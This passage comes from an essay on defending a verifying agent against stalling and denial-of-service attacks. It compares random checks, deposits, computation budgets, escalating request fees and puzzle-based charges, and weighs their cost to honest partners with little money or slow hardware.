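The agent can save computation by checking only some of its partners, as long as they can't predict which ones. Suppose it checks each partner with probability q and cooperates with those it doesn't check. A partner that defects gets 3 if the agent doesn't check it and 0 if it does, for an average of 3(1 − q). An honest partner gets 2 unless a check fails to verify it, for an average of 2 − 0.2q. A partner does better by being honest when q is above 1/2.8, or about 36%.

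If every partner responded to this incentive by being honest, an agent would earn 1.91 per partner by checking 36% of them and 1.74 by checking them all. Random checks also reduce the damage from attackers who only want to waste the agent's computation, because most of their requests never trigger a check.

These gains depend on partners changing their behaviour. If 40% of them attack regardless of what the agent does, the agent earns 0.86 by checking 36% of partners and 0.964 by checking all of them. The default action also matters, because if the agent trusts partners when its budget runs out, a staller gets 3 whether or not the agent checks it, and no rate of checking deters it.

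The agent also has an incentive to stop checking once all its partners have become honest, as does the watcher of an honest rollup operator. It therefore needs a way to commit to its checking rate, for example by letting outsiders see how many checks it has carried out.

A larger penalty makes fewer checks necessary. If partners put down a deposit of 8 and lost it whenever a check failed to verify them, checking 10% of them would be enough. But the agent would fail to verify one in ten of the honest partners it checked, so one honest partner in 100 would lose its deposit for being slow. When the gain from cheating is very large, random checks save almost nothing, as in Landis's rollup example.

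### One budget for all partners

An agent that meets 100 partners an hour in the model uses 60 × 3 + 40 × 10 = 580 steps. If an attacker sends it another 1,000 requests, it uses 10,000 more steps. No single check exceeds its limit, but the extra steps cost the agent 200, about twice what it earns from its 100 ordinary partners.

A total budget of, say, 1,000 steps an hour limits this loss. It has to count every kind of work, including successful checks, as the engineers who patched KeyTrap discovered. But a total budget makes it easier to shut out honest partners. Only 420 steps are left in an ordinary hour, so 42 extra requests use them all, and any more take steps from honest partners.

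The agent can reduce the harm by giving each new check a few steps before it returns to the older ones. The honest partners it can verify need only about 2.2 steps on average, so most of them would no longer wait behind stallers. This helps much less if the attacker sends so many requests that running just the first few steps of all of them exceeds the budget. Dropping requests at random also keeps the work within the budget, but Juels and Brainard object that legitimate clients then have to keep retrying.

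A separate allowance for each partner would stop one attacker from using up everyone's steps, provided the attacker couldn't pose as many different partners. Nygren (2016), an internet draft also called *Client Puzzles*, similarly notes that limits on how often a client may contact a server work best against a few machines and are much harder to apply against many. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes that a person vouch for every program that visits a website, which would limit how many identities one person could use there. An agent couldn't rely on such a system until it existed, and attackers might still bribe or trick other people into vouching for them.

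Another method charges more for each request than for the last, whoever sends it, so an attacker gains nothing by using many names. *Bankrupting DoS Attackers* (Chakraborty, Islam and colleagues, 2022) analyses a server that charges 1 unit of money, computing or some other resource for the first request, 2 for the second, 3 for the third, and so on. The server resets the charge to 1 whenever it estimates that about one honest request has arrived.

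Suppose the fee starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each request. If an attacker sends 100 requests and an honest client then sends one, the attacker pays 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 and the client pays 101. Serving all the requests costs the server another 101, so the attacker spends 25 times as much as the client and server combined, who spend 202. With a flat fee of 1, the attacker would have spent 100 and the client and server 102.

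If the server's estimates are reasonably accurate and the number of honest requests stays the same, an attacker who uses 100 times as many resources makes the other side use only about ten times as many. The server needs only a rough estimate of how many requests are honest, which it can often get from past traffic, and doesn't have to identify which ones they are. If the estimate is poor, the guarantee gets much weaker.

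On a slow connection, the price may rise while an honest client's payment is on its way. The server then rejects the request, and the client has to pay again. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore designed a second version in which the price moves only between powers of two, so that it changes less often.

### Published and hidden limits

Hiding the budget doesn't stop attackers from writing code that exceeds it, because they can write an endless loop without knowing the limit. Even if an attacker knows that the limit is 10 steps per check, it can't make the agent use more.

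Hiding the limit helps mainly when the attacker has to stay within a limit of its own. In the 2013 tournament, Quinn could safely wait nine seconds because everyone knew the limit was ten. If the organiser had picked a secret limit between five and fifteen seconds, Quinn would have risked forfeiting. An attacker that can try repeatedly may still find a hidden limit by sending slower and slower requests until the agent refuses one.

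Honest partners lose more from a secret limit, because they can't make sure their code is quick enough to check. Domain owners already have this problem because resolvers have different limits. In the model, if publishing the limit led half of the slow honest partners to simplify their code, the agent would verify 95% of honest partners instead of 90% and earn at least 0.06 more per partner.

Chakraborty and colleagues give some evidence that a defence can work even when the attacker knows how it operates. Their guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the pricing rule, the method of estimating honest traffic and the pattern of that traffic. They also prove that no rule can do much better by adding random choices. Their analysis is about prices for requests, and it doesn't apply directly to a limit on the length of a check.

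Random checks work only if partners don't know whom the agent will check. The agent can publish the rate and the limit but keep the choice of partners secret until the deal begins.

### Partners who are honest but can't pay

Requiring payment or computation before each check may shut out honest partners who have little money or slow computers. Laurie and Clayton found this problem with email when they examined a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Most people sent few messages, but computational puzzles hard enough to stop spam would have prevented between 0.62% and 1.56% of customers from sending all the legitimate email they sent that day. Between 5% and 13% would have had trouble during their busiest hours, because many people switch on their computers only shortly before sending.

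Differences in hardware made this worse. A puzzle that took ten seconds on a fast desktop computer of the time could take more than an hour on a handheld device. Researchers have since designed puzzles that depend on memory speed rather than processor speed, which narrows the gap between the slowest and fastest machines to about a factor of four.

The objection is strong against a fixed charge for everyone, but an agent often doesn't need one. In the model, an agent that charges nothing still earns 0.964 per partner when 40% of its partners waste as much of its computing as they can. Unless it also faces a flood of extra requests, it needs a charge only when about 90% of its partners are attackers. It can therefore charge nothing in ordinary times, as Juels and Brainard suggest, and as Chakraborty and colleagues do too.

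When an agent must require computational work from its partners, it can exempt some of them. Dwork and Naor let each user keep a list of frequent correspondents whose messages need no proof of work. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposes requiring proof of work only for messages that a spam filter flags as suspicious. Neither exemption fully protects an honest newcomer, who isn't on anyone's list and whose messages a filter may wrongly flag.

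A deposit is easier on poor partners than a fee because most honest partners get it back, but a poor partner still has to own or borrow the money first. The agent could accept a proof in place of the deposit. This suits a partner with simple code, because checking the proof takes so little computation that the agent has little need for a payment.

Some methods deliberately favour clients with more computing power. *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (2020) describes a scheme in which clients choose how hard a puzzle to solve and the server gives priority to those who solve the hardest ones. During an attack, a client with a slow computer would wait behind everyone with a faster one, including the attacker.

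An agent can reserve part of its budget for partners who pay nothing. If it reserves 100 of its 1,000 steps an hour, it can run at least ten free checks and choose who gets them by lottery. An attacker who floods the lottery can't use up the other 900 steps. But if ten honest partners and 990 attackers enter, each honest partner has about a 1% chance of a free check each hour and would wait about 100 hours on average.
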